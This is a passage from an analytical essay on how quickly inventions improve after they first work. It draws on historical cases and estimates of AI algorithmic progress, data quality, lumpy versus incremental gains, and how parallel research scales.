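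Part of that fall may reflect smaller profit margins. The first American mills priced just below British imports and well above their own costs, so the 1867 figure probably includes a large profit. But the mills were still very profitable at the end of the decade, so their costs had probably fallen a lot too.

Bessen and Nuvolari argue that firms can help their rivals like this without losing profit, because a new method often can't supply the whole market at first, and until it can, the cost of the old method sets the price. If the old method costs $100 a ton and the new one $60, a firm that uses the new method makes $40 a ton whether or not its neighbour also uses it. This changes once the new method takes over. In 1877, when American Bessemer steel first made up more than half of the rails sold in the country, the mills stopped advertising their licence to newcomers and tried to keep them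 out.

Early aviation had a similar open period. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) describes how experimenters shared results through publications, clubs, letters and visits, and treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents from before 1900 more like articles than like property. The Wright brothers learned from this community and then left it. WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation* recounts that they applied for a patent on their control system in 1903 and received it in 1906, to the dismay of Octave Chanute, whose design they had used. Public flights in 1908 started an industry in several countries, based largely on knowledge anyone could use.

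From 1909 to 1917 the Wrights sued other builders, most famously Glenn Curtiss. Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* describes the cases as slow and expensive. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the government could not find one American aircraft fit for military service, according to *Time* magazine. Officials then pushed the manufacturers into a patent pool, which let them use each other's inventions for a modest fee.

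The lawsuits are a plausible but unproven cause of the American delay. Great Patent's *The Wright Brothers' Patent Nearly Grounded American Aviation* notes that some economists think the manufacturers faced no real patent barrier. European builders had also been supplying armies at war since 1914, while American builders had no such customer at home. Watt's patent is better evidence that one owner can hold up everyone else's small improvements, because the duty figures from Cornwall show that improvement stalled there.

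### AlexNet, Go and GPT-2

Software engineers can try a change without building a new engine, and gains in software have come much faster. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much computation later neural networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy at recognising images. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Researchers at many universities and companies contributed and published most of their designs.

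A factor of 44 in seven years is about 1.7 a year, well below the threefold yearly fall that Genewein and colleagues cite, so the estimate depends heavily on the method and the years covered. One critic thought even 44 overstated the progress of software in general, and compared it to starting with an uncompressed image, shrinking the file a little more each year and calling the result a gain in efficiency. That is a fair warning against applying the number to other software. But Hanson expected the first working general system to be inefficient too, so AlexNet is a useful example here.

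Go programs improved faster still. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, a version about a year older, with an eighth of the compute. In 2019 David Wu described KataGo, another self-taught program, which overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. Facebook had used thousands of such chips for two weeks. Wu put the reduction in compute at about 50-fold. Some of it came from techniques that work only for Go, and the rest could apply to other problems. Wu wrote the paper alone, so the reduction did not come from the large team that first reached this level of play.

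The largest of the three gains was in the cost of matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in early 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000, based on using 32 Google TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each. By early 2026, his small project nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

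Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how that factor might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | An Epoch AI trend of 30% more calculation per dollar each year, over seven years |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Guess |
| Optimisation for the particular chips and set-up | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better training data | 8 | Guess |
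| Product | 600 | Karpathy's two cost figures |

Only the total and the hardware trend are based on data. Byrnes offered the other three numbers as one combination that would fit, and any three that multiply to about 100 would fit equally well. He says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model. His reason for the large data factor is that OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, while nanochat learns from educational material that people selected with far more care.

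The hardware factor of 6 also looks too low for this pair of machines. The hourly price of a chip fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.6, and by the manufacturers' ratings an H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a TPU v3. Together these give a hardware factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of about 28 for everything else. If data did contribute a factor of 8, algorithms and optimisation together contributed about 3.5. This is only a rough check, because peak ratings are a crude guide to real speed, but it suggests that researchers' cleverness may account for even less of the fall than Byrnes allows.

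That would favor Byrnes's side of the argument with Greenblatt about how long a new method takes to perfect. Byrnes thinks that people working on a machine-learning method quickly get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. He sees the history of language models as evidence for this, though not strong evidence. If he is right, more of the room for improvement in a first general system would lie in its data and chips, and less in its algorithms, than the 600-fold figure suggests.

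### How fast others catch up today

GPT-2 was seven years old when nanochat matched it, and few people had tried to match it cheaply in the meantime. With newer systems, many companies try to do this at the same time. Researchers use the term *catch-up* progress for how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, has become a starting point for this question. It scores models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten common tests. For each level on the index, it picks out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell.

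The estimates varied widely by level, from about twofold a year to nearly 30,000-fold. The weighted average was almost 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. The usual figure before then was threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but that study covered 2012 to 2023 and left out the extra training that developers now give a model after its first, general phase. The author also considered the other literature and settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

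Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the trend easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests, and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. At 60-fold a year, a tenfold saving should take about seven months.

A critic objected in the comments that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and recalculated. The average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

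Other objections are stronger. The method picks the model that used the least compute at each level, so it tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. Such errors in the underlying database had pushed an early version of the result to 200-fold. Developers also train newer models with well-known tests in mind, which raises scores more than ability. And recent models reason at length before they answer, which saves training compute but takes more compute with each use. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low, and forecast a 13-fold fall for the year to September 2026.

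Ho and colleagues had tried almost the same method in 2025. They found yearly falls between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and put the result in an appendix because they didn't trust it. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the yearly fall at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than new algorithms. In Byrnes's guesses for GPT-2, data is also the largest single factor, though it doesn't account for most of the gain.

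A reasonable central estimate from this evidence is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10- to 20-fold a year, though the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. At 20-fold, a capability that first took $100 million of training compute would take $5 million a year later and $250,000 after two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

These are savings in training, and running a model is a separate expense. The newer Qwen model costs more to run than the older one on the same tests because it writes far more text before it answers. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the price of a given level of test performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. That slower rate may matter more for a first general system that costs more to run than the people it could replace.

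### Why the frontier moves more slowly

A 20-fold yearly saving for followers does not mean that the leading developer's methods get 20 times better each year. Followers know that the goal is possible, and often roughly how the leader reached it. They can use the leader's model to produce training data for their own, including by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The leader may also have used more compute than necessary, because the first developer to reach a level often gets there by using more compute than anyone else. In the LessWrong data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the higher levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. That gap reflects Grok 3's inefficient use of compute rather than a week of improvement in AI methods.

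Progress at the frontier is also much harder to measure than catch-up, which can be measured with only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To compare today's best methods with those of 2012, researchers would have to know what the older methods could have done with today's compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers usually train a series of small models with the old method and extrapolate.

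The gap between the two rates could be smaller than it looks. If extra compute helps less and less at the frontier, better methods become the main way to advance, and leaders will put more effort into finding them. The LessWrong author raised this possibility but was unsure how quickly the benefit of extra compute declines on practical tasks.

The catch-up rate affects how soon rivals could build their own version of the first general system. How fast the leader moves beyond human level depends on the frontier rate, which is lower and less certain.

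### What the cases have in common

| Invention | Starting point | Measure | Gain | Years | Average factor per year | Who improved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Smeaton's engine, 1772 | Water lifted per bushel of coal | Over 10-fold | 72 | 1.03 | Watt, then Cornish engineers |
| Steel rails | First US Bessemer rails, 1867 | Price minus cost of pig iron | 4.5-fold | 10 | 1.16 | Engineers at about a dozen licensed mills |
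| Image recognition | AlexNet, 2012 | Training compute | 44-fold | 7 | 1.7 | Many research groups |
| Go | AlphaZero's method, 2017 | Training compute | 50-fold | Under 2 | At least 7 | Mainly Wu |
| Language | GPT-2, 2019 | Training cost | 600-fold | 7 | 2.5 | Karpathy, building on the whole field |

In every case, the first working version was far from the best one. This fits Yudkowsky's view of how much is left to improve better than the idea that an invention arrives nearly finished. But even the quickest gains took more than a year. Most of the people who made them were not the original inventors, but they could see what others had done and usually had some agreed measure of success. In *Episodes of Collective Invention*, Meyer found similar open discussion among the makers of early personal computers.

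The yearly rates differ enormously, and the time it takes to test an idea probably explains much of the difference. A Cornish engineer had to wait for a mine to order a new engine, then run it for months to see how the parts held up. Karpathy could train a complete model in three hours. A first general system that took a whole data centre months to train would be more like the Cornish engine, although engineers could still test many changes on smaller models.

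These cases are a biased sample of inventions. Historians study technologies that succeeded, and an invention that worked once and never improved has no progress to plot. Inventions whose makers shared their results are also better recorded. We know the duty of Cornish engines because the mines published it, while a firm that made equal progress in secret would be missing from the table. The AI data over-represent developers who disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at one of the levels, but the catch-up analysis omits it because OpenAI did not disclose enough for such an estimate.

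People also need a reason to make improvements. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal, and most British engineers outside Cornwall kept using Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s, decades after Cornwall had shown how to save fuel. The owner of an expensive general AI system would have as strong a reason to cut costs as any Cornish mine owner had.

None of these inventions could do research. A better steam engine pumped more water but could not help design a better valve, and neither GPT-2 nor AlphaGo could help design its successor. People did nearly all the work of improving these inventions, and the number of people doing it grew only as fast as firms could hire and train them. The first working general system could join in that work, so earlier inventions can show how gains accumulate when people do the work, but not what happens once the number of people is no longer the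 limit. The most recent AI figures may already be a partial exception. Developers now use existing models to write code and produce training data for new ones, so AI probably accounts for some of the catch-up rate, though nobody has measured how much.

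## Many small changes or a few large ones

Karpathy matched GPT-2 for about one six-hundredth of its original cost, but we can't tell from that total whether the saving came from a few big ideas or hundreds of minor ones. Researchers call progress *lumpy* when a few large advances account for most of it. Lumpiness matters mainly because it affects how far one developer can get ahead of the rest.

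Suppose several developers each become ten times as efficient each year, on average, through their own research, and none can copy another. If the gain comes from about 100 discoveries of 2.3% each, luck will typically move a developer's count about ten above or below the average. Ten extra discoveries make a developer 1.26 times as efficient as the average one, a lead of roughly five weeks. Now suppose that progress comes from discoveries that each raise efficiency tenfold, and that each developer makes one a year on average. One extra discovery then gives a developer a year's lead, and in a given year about 37% of developers will make none and about 26% will make two or more.

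Hanson points out in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that tasks can be lumpy as well as discoveries. One broad system might do many jobs far more efficiently than a collection of narrow ones. But developers could still improve such a system in small steps, and Hanson thinks innovation is "rarely that lumpy".

### Hanson's citation test

His most concrete evidence comes from academic citations. He reasoned that bigger advances are cited more, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should also have unusually unequal citations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that researches the future of AI, he said that citations are about equally lumpy in every field and "not that lumpy", because the few most-cited papers collect a relatively small share of the total.

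The claim that fields are alike has decent support. In *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano divided each article's citations by the average for its discipline and found that the distributions for different disciplines then fell on a single curve. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan ran a larger check in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) and found that many fields have similar distributions, but with too many exceptions to call the pattern universal.

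The claim that citations aren't very lumpy is harder to defend. According to *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014), the top 25% of an institution's papers collect about 75% of its citations. Citations to leading scientists' articles are even more uneven. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) found that the top 1% of these articles collect 30% of the citations, the top 10% collect 71%, and the bottom half collect 2.7%. So AI could be a typical field and still owe much of its progress to a few papers.

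Citations are also a loose measure of progress, because people tend to cite what others already cite and AI companies keep some of their best methods secret. Hanson himself noticed that if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, every field will show the same curve, however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely.

By his own test, computer science has recently become lumpier. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, then rose to 0.69 before falling slightly.

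The coefficient may have risen more because the field became crowded than because advances became larger. From 2017 to 2025, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%, and over the whole period more than half of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI. If many newcomers cite the same few famous papers, the coefficient rises even when new advances are no larger than before.

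Lu and colleagues also tracked new ideas, counting a noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and declined after each jump. This suggests that a large advance makes many small ones possible. It also fits the lesson Hanson draws from Engelbart, that key insights need many small insights too. Hanson also cites a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps account for only a small fraction of the total improvement.

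Records in other fields show a similar mixture. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) covers 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, including 385 in AI. Most attempts fell in long stretches without a new record, and records tended to come in clusters. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, a thousand attempts would produce about 7.5 records on average, and the total would grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Actual records accumulated faster than that. The study explains this with a model in which occasional radical changes change what is possible and many refinements then build on them. A single project can show the same mixture. When an AI agent redesigned an image-recognition network, its first successful change produced about four-fifths of the improvement (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*,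 2026).

### How rare large jumps are

A more direct approach is to look for sudden jumps in performance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, at least on measures that people cared about. AI Impacts had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases. It excluded jumps from nothing to something, since every new kind of product makes one when it first appears.

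AI Impacts then considered reasons why AI might be different. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, as Byrnes believes. It replied that people have invented plenty of simple things, and large jumps were still rare. Another is that a developer can copy a finished system thousands of times at once. But that is true of all software, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on as many machines. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it's hard to see how it could create one. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, though it called the question open.

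Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the old trend in Go, which is right at the threshold. Hanson agreed that AlphaGo, the earlier program, was a lump, but thought computing had produced lumps of that size for 70 years. He compared AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught successor, to a single large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's view of how often such earthquakes happen.

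Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that large jumps are rare because when thousands of researchers pursue a valuable goal, their work splits into many small streams. It says a large jump could still happen if a new technique improves faster with scale than the old one, as the Transformer did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also calls sudden large improvements rare but possible, and describes the evidence as highly limited.

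### Taking a language model apart

For language models, researchers can do better than base rates by putting old components back into a modern system and measuring how much worse it gets. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to identify which methods produced that gain.

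They began with a very small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and retuned the learning rate. Then they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to predict text as well as the original.

| Modern component | Alternative | Compute multiplier |
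|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each main step of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling (RMSNorm) | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | The original schedule | Under 1.05 |

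None of these reached a factor of two. Their combined effect was also smaller than the table suggests. When the team reversed four kinds of change at once, to get back to something like the 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying the separate effects. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one piece at a time, compared with a predicted 21.7 times.

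Their explanation is that the parts of a design are suited to one another. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts weren't designed for it. Comparing the two engines in a modern car would then overstate how much better the modern engine is.

The combined gain from the small changes is far below 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other research for three things they couldn't easily test: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each unit of text. Even with these included, the total was about 76-fold.

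### Changes that gain more at larger scale

The missing factor could come from *scale-dependent improvements*, changes whose multiplier grows with the amount of compute. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

prediction error − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α describes how fast extra compute reduces the rest of the error. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer's multiplier grows as *C* to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. For the 2017-style Transformer α was 0.089, so the four later kinds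 of change hardly affected the rate.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, showed that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Following the earlier rule wasted almost no compute in training runs of around 10²⁰ calculations, but it wasted a lot in larger ones.

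Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a log scale, which is a fair way to divide up gains that multiply because it counts every doubling equally. The scale-independent changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts this to about 9% a year and notes that the rate is much lower than other measures of progress.

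A large idea may not produce a large jump. The Transformer was a single invention, but much of its measured benefit came over the following years, as developers built bigger models. By the paper's estimate, it was worth about a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels. At the pace Ho and colleagues found, 2.83-fold a year, that is about four years of progress, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But that pace already includes the Transformer's own contribution. At the 9% a year that came from small changes, the same gain would take about 50 years. Whether the Transformer counts as one of history's rare jumps therefore depends almost entirely on which trend it is measured against.

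Gundlach and colleagues give another example of how much measured progress depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, so developers buy more chips but invent nothing new. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

Scale-dependent improvements favour developers with a lot of compute, both because the gains are larger for them and because a promising idea may look unremarkable in a small experiment. But one rich developer may find it hard to keep such improvements to itself. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that at today's scale even a terrible version of the Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good version. Rivals with enough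 chips wouldn't need much skill to notice the improvement. A large improvement of this kind gives the leader a long advantage over small developers, but probably a much shorter one over developers with similar compute.

### How far to trust the 88%

The experiments were tiny. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips, and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ calculations. To estimate the gain at 2023 levels of computation, the team extended the lines by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. If the true gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to match the results at 10¹⁶ calculations. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold. The two big changes account for most of the gain in every variant the team tried, so their share is more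 reliable than the total.

The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on scaling up LSTMs. The authors accept that better settings might narrow the gap. No one has settled the question with full-sized models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from the test scores of real models, had too little data to check whether gains depend on scale and assumed that they don't.

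Another limit is that the study stops in 2023, includes no experiments on training data, and leaves out the later stages of training that teach models to reason. The paper cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about ten times the initial training compute. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader said that the field had produced more than 40 innovations while the paper tested six. The reader's examples came mostly from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They included a training method called Muon, which supposedly gave a factor of two by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that these innovations were important but came after the period the paper covers.

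Some of the omissions may strengthen the case for a few large changes. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² calculations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain was still growing. These results would make mixture of experts a third large change.

### What AI companies report finding

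AI developers describe a steady flow of small improvements. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading AI company regularly discovers new compute multipliers, which are changes that get the same result from less compute. Most are about 1.2, some are around 2, and occasionally one is about 10. He guessed that together they cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold that his team had estimated in 2020. One multiplier of 2 and four of 1.2 would be enough for that, since 2 × 1.2⁴ is about 4.1.

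This is valuable evidence because outsiders rarely see such work. But Amodei was also arguing in the essay that a cheap new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had alarmed American investors, was less remarkable than it seemed. He used the fourfold figure to support this, and the faster costs normally fall, the stronger his argument is. His description also doesn't settle whether progress comes mostly from small finds or large ones, because he didn't give the ratio between them. A tenfold find contributes as much as nearly thirteen small ones, so the small finds contribute more in total only if there are at least thirteen of them for every large one.

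Byrnes thinks Amodei counts some gains twice. Fourfold a year for seven years would be over 16,000-fold, and Byrnes takes the claim to be at least 3,000-fold even on a cautious reading. He can't find changes that would account for a gain that large. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the correction of its settings, have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

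He suspects that much of the rest comes from fitting software to hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company may record a multiplier of 1.5, but it has only recovered what it lost. Multiplying that 1.5 by the growth in the number of chips counts the same gain twice. The same can happen when a new chip handles less precise numbers efficiently and engineers adapt model training to use them.

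Published figures fit his account. A reader of the post listed the share of peak chip speed that large training runs achieved, which was 30% on a single chip in 2019 and about 40% on 16,000 chips in 2024, with a high of 55% in between. The share less than doubled over several years of constant work, and it can never exceed 100%.

Other readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate and never said it had applied for seven years. Byrnes answered that improvements should have been easier to find in 2020 than now, though someone pointed out that far more people are looking for them now. The readers are right about what Amodei wrote, and a fourfold rate in 2025 is compatible with much slower progress before then.

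Still, Byrnes's distinction is useful for thinking about a first general system. Without the work of the engineers in his example, the new chips would be partly wasted, so Amodei can be right that companies make many small improvements. But if the number and type of chips stayed the same, some of that work would not be needed. The remaining work would be fixing the inefficiency of the first version. Byrnes guesses that this kind of tuning could make a careless early version 20 times faster, and a more mature one perhaps three times faster. Some of it takes very little thought. In a contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, one entry saved 9% of the time by installing a newer version of a standard software library.

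### Better data

The usual lists of inventions also miss most of the work on training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are almost the same, but Qwen3 scores far higher on tests, which Millidge attributes to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it generated by other models. Companies also pay doctors and scientists to write examples, and two of the largest suppliers of such examples each had revenue of around $1 billion.

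Epoch AI finds the argument plausible for a different reason. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would need about a millionth of the compute that GPT-2's methods would need for the same result. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI, writing in early 2026, also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent changes can't easily explain that improvement, but better data can.

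Millidge admitted to arguing from experience and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data made more difference. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better data were equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better model design.

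Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ calculations, and the result may not hold for large models. A small model gains a lot from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data stops helping once there is enough compute. The experiment also undervalues model design, as Patel and Han point out, because many design changes don't save compute but stop very large training runs from breaking down. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how far people can filter it.

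If data did contribute this much, progress has depended less on a few large changes than the 88% figure implies. No one has broken the data gain into individual changes, but the work behind it is many small jobs, such as writing examples, removing junk and building practice tasks. This work also takes money more than insight, so a well-funded rival could do most of it too.

### How improvements combine

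On Amodei's scale, a small find is a 1.2-fold gain and a large one is tenfold, so thirteen small finds multiply to 10.7-fold, slightly more than one large one. This holds only if every change keeps its full effect when combined with the others. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the modern Transformer, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold, or about two thirds of the expected gain on a log scale. If the thirteen finds interfered with each other to the same degree, they would yield about a 4.9-fold gain, and reaching tenfold would take nineteen.

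This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the amount of interference is very uncertain. The two-thirds figure includes the switch to the Transformer, a single change worth about sixfold that kept nearly all its effect. The four smaller kinds of change kept less than a quarter of theirs, and at that rate the thirteen finds would yield only a 1.7-fold gain. But that result came from lines fitted across models of many sizes. When the team compared individual training runs, the four gave a combined 2.7-fold gain, which would imply about 6.4-fold for the thirteen.

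Patel and Han's results also show a loss when the gains from data and design are combined. Multiplying the separate compute gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold, but the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. That is about 71% of the expected gain on a log scale, close to the two thirds in the other experiment. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because they roughly add up in test scores, but better data and better designs may partly fix the same weaknesses.

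How much a developer loses in practice depends on how it measures its improvements. Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a finished model. If two parts work only as a pair, removing either one loses the whole benefit, so each appears responsible for all of it. A team that adds changes one at a time, testing each on top of the last, avoids this double counting, because gains measured that way multiply. The outcome is harder to predict when thirteen teams start from the same published model and each finds a 1.2-fold improvement. Several may have fixed the same fault in different ways, in which case the later fixes add little. Or two teams may each have half of something that works only when the halves are combined.

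## How much faster many developers go than one

Thirteen teams can build on the same model only if they all have access to it. If the first working general system ran on a gaming computer, millions of people could try to improve it. If a company kept it in a private data centre, the company's staff would do most of the work. The number of developers would differ hugely between the two cases, but the speed of progress would differ much less, because people working on the same thing at the same time partly repeat each other's work.

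### Who could take part

Developers can improve an AI system in many places. In *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, Skarupke reviews two years of progress in language models and finds dozens of small improvements alongside a few big ones. Some improve a model's initial training, such as cleaner data or a better *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters as it learns. Others improve later training, when a model practises reasoning or learns to handle longer documents. Developers also improve the software around a model, for instance to let it search the web or run small programs, and they cut the model's running cost by storing its parameters as less precise numbers.

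If the system ran on a consumer graphics card, a hobbyist could rewrite the surrounding software, try to make the system cheaper to run, and train it further. Hobbyists might still be unable to repeat the original training, since training a model takes far more hardware than running it. But individuals can now train more than they used to. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes building a model with 3.8 billion parameters from scratch in the evenings. Vergnes debugged on a gaming card, then rented eight data-centre chips for 43 hours. The model scored 0.384 on a set of tests where GPT-2 scores about 0.26, a clear improvement but nowhere near general ability.

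Some systems too big for a home computer also have *open weights*, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the system. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 500 gigabytes, so holding them takes at least seven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university or a medium-sized company can rent that many. It could then attempt changes like the one Meta made between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which raised the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens (units of text) to 128,000. Skarupke attributes that increase mostly to a better understanding of how to stretch the model's encoding of word positions.

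When a system stays inside one firm, outsiders can only send it requests. They can still write better instructions, connect it to other programs, check its answers, and send easy jobs to a cheaper model.

| Where the system runs | Training method | Later training | Surrounding software | Running cost | What a test takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a consumer graphics card | Individuals can experiment on small models | Individuals can make modest changes | Anyone can change it | Anyone can try to cut it | Minutes to days on one card |
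| On a cluster, with open weights | A full repeat needs a much larger cluster and the training data | Groups that can rent the chips | Anyone who can pay to run the system | Groups that can rent the chips | Repeated runs on rented chips |
| Inside one firm | Staff only | Staff only, unless the firm sells a tuning service | Any customer | Staff only, though customers can use the system more sparingly | The firm's cluster for staff, paid requests for customers |

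A very expensive first system would probably belong in the bottom row, because most people couldn't afford to experiment with it even if the owner published the weights.

### The parallel-work penalty

The *parallel-work penalty* is the shortfall when doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. Researchers often describe it with an exponent, λ (lambda). If *N* people work at once, the pace is proportional to *N*^λ. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and at λ = 0 extra people make no difference.

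| Increase in researchers | Pace at λ = 0.4 | Pace at λ = 0.5 | Pace at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times | 10 times | 25 times |

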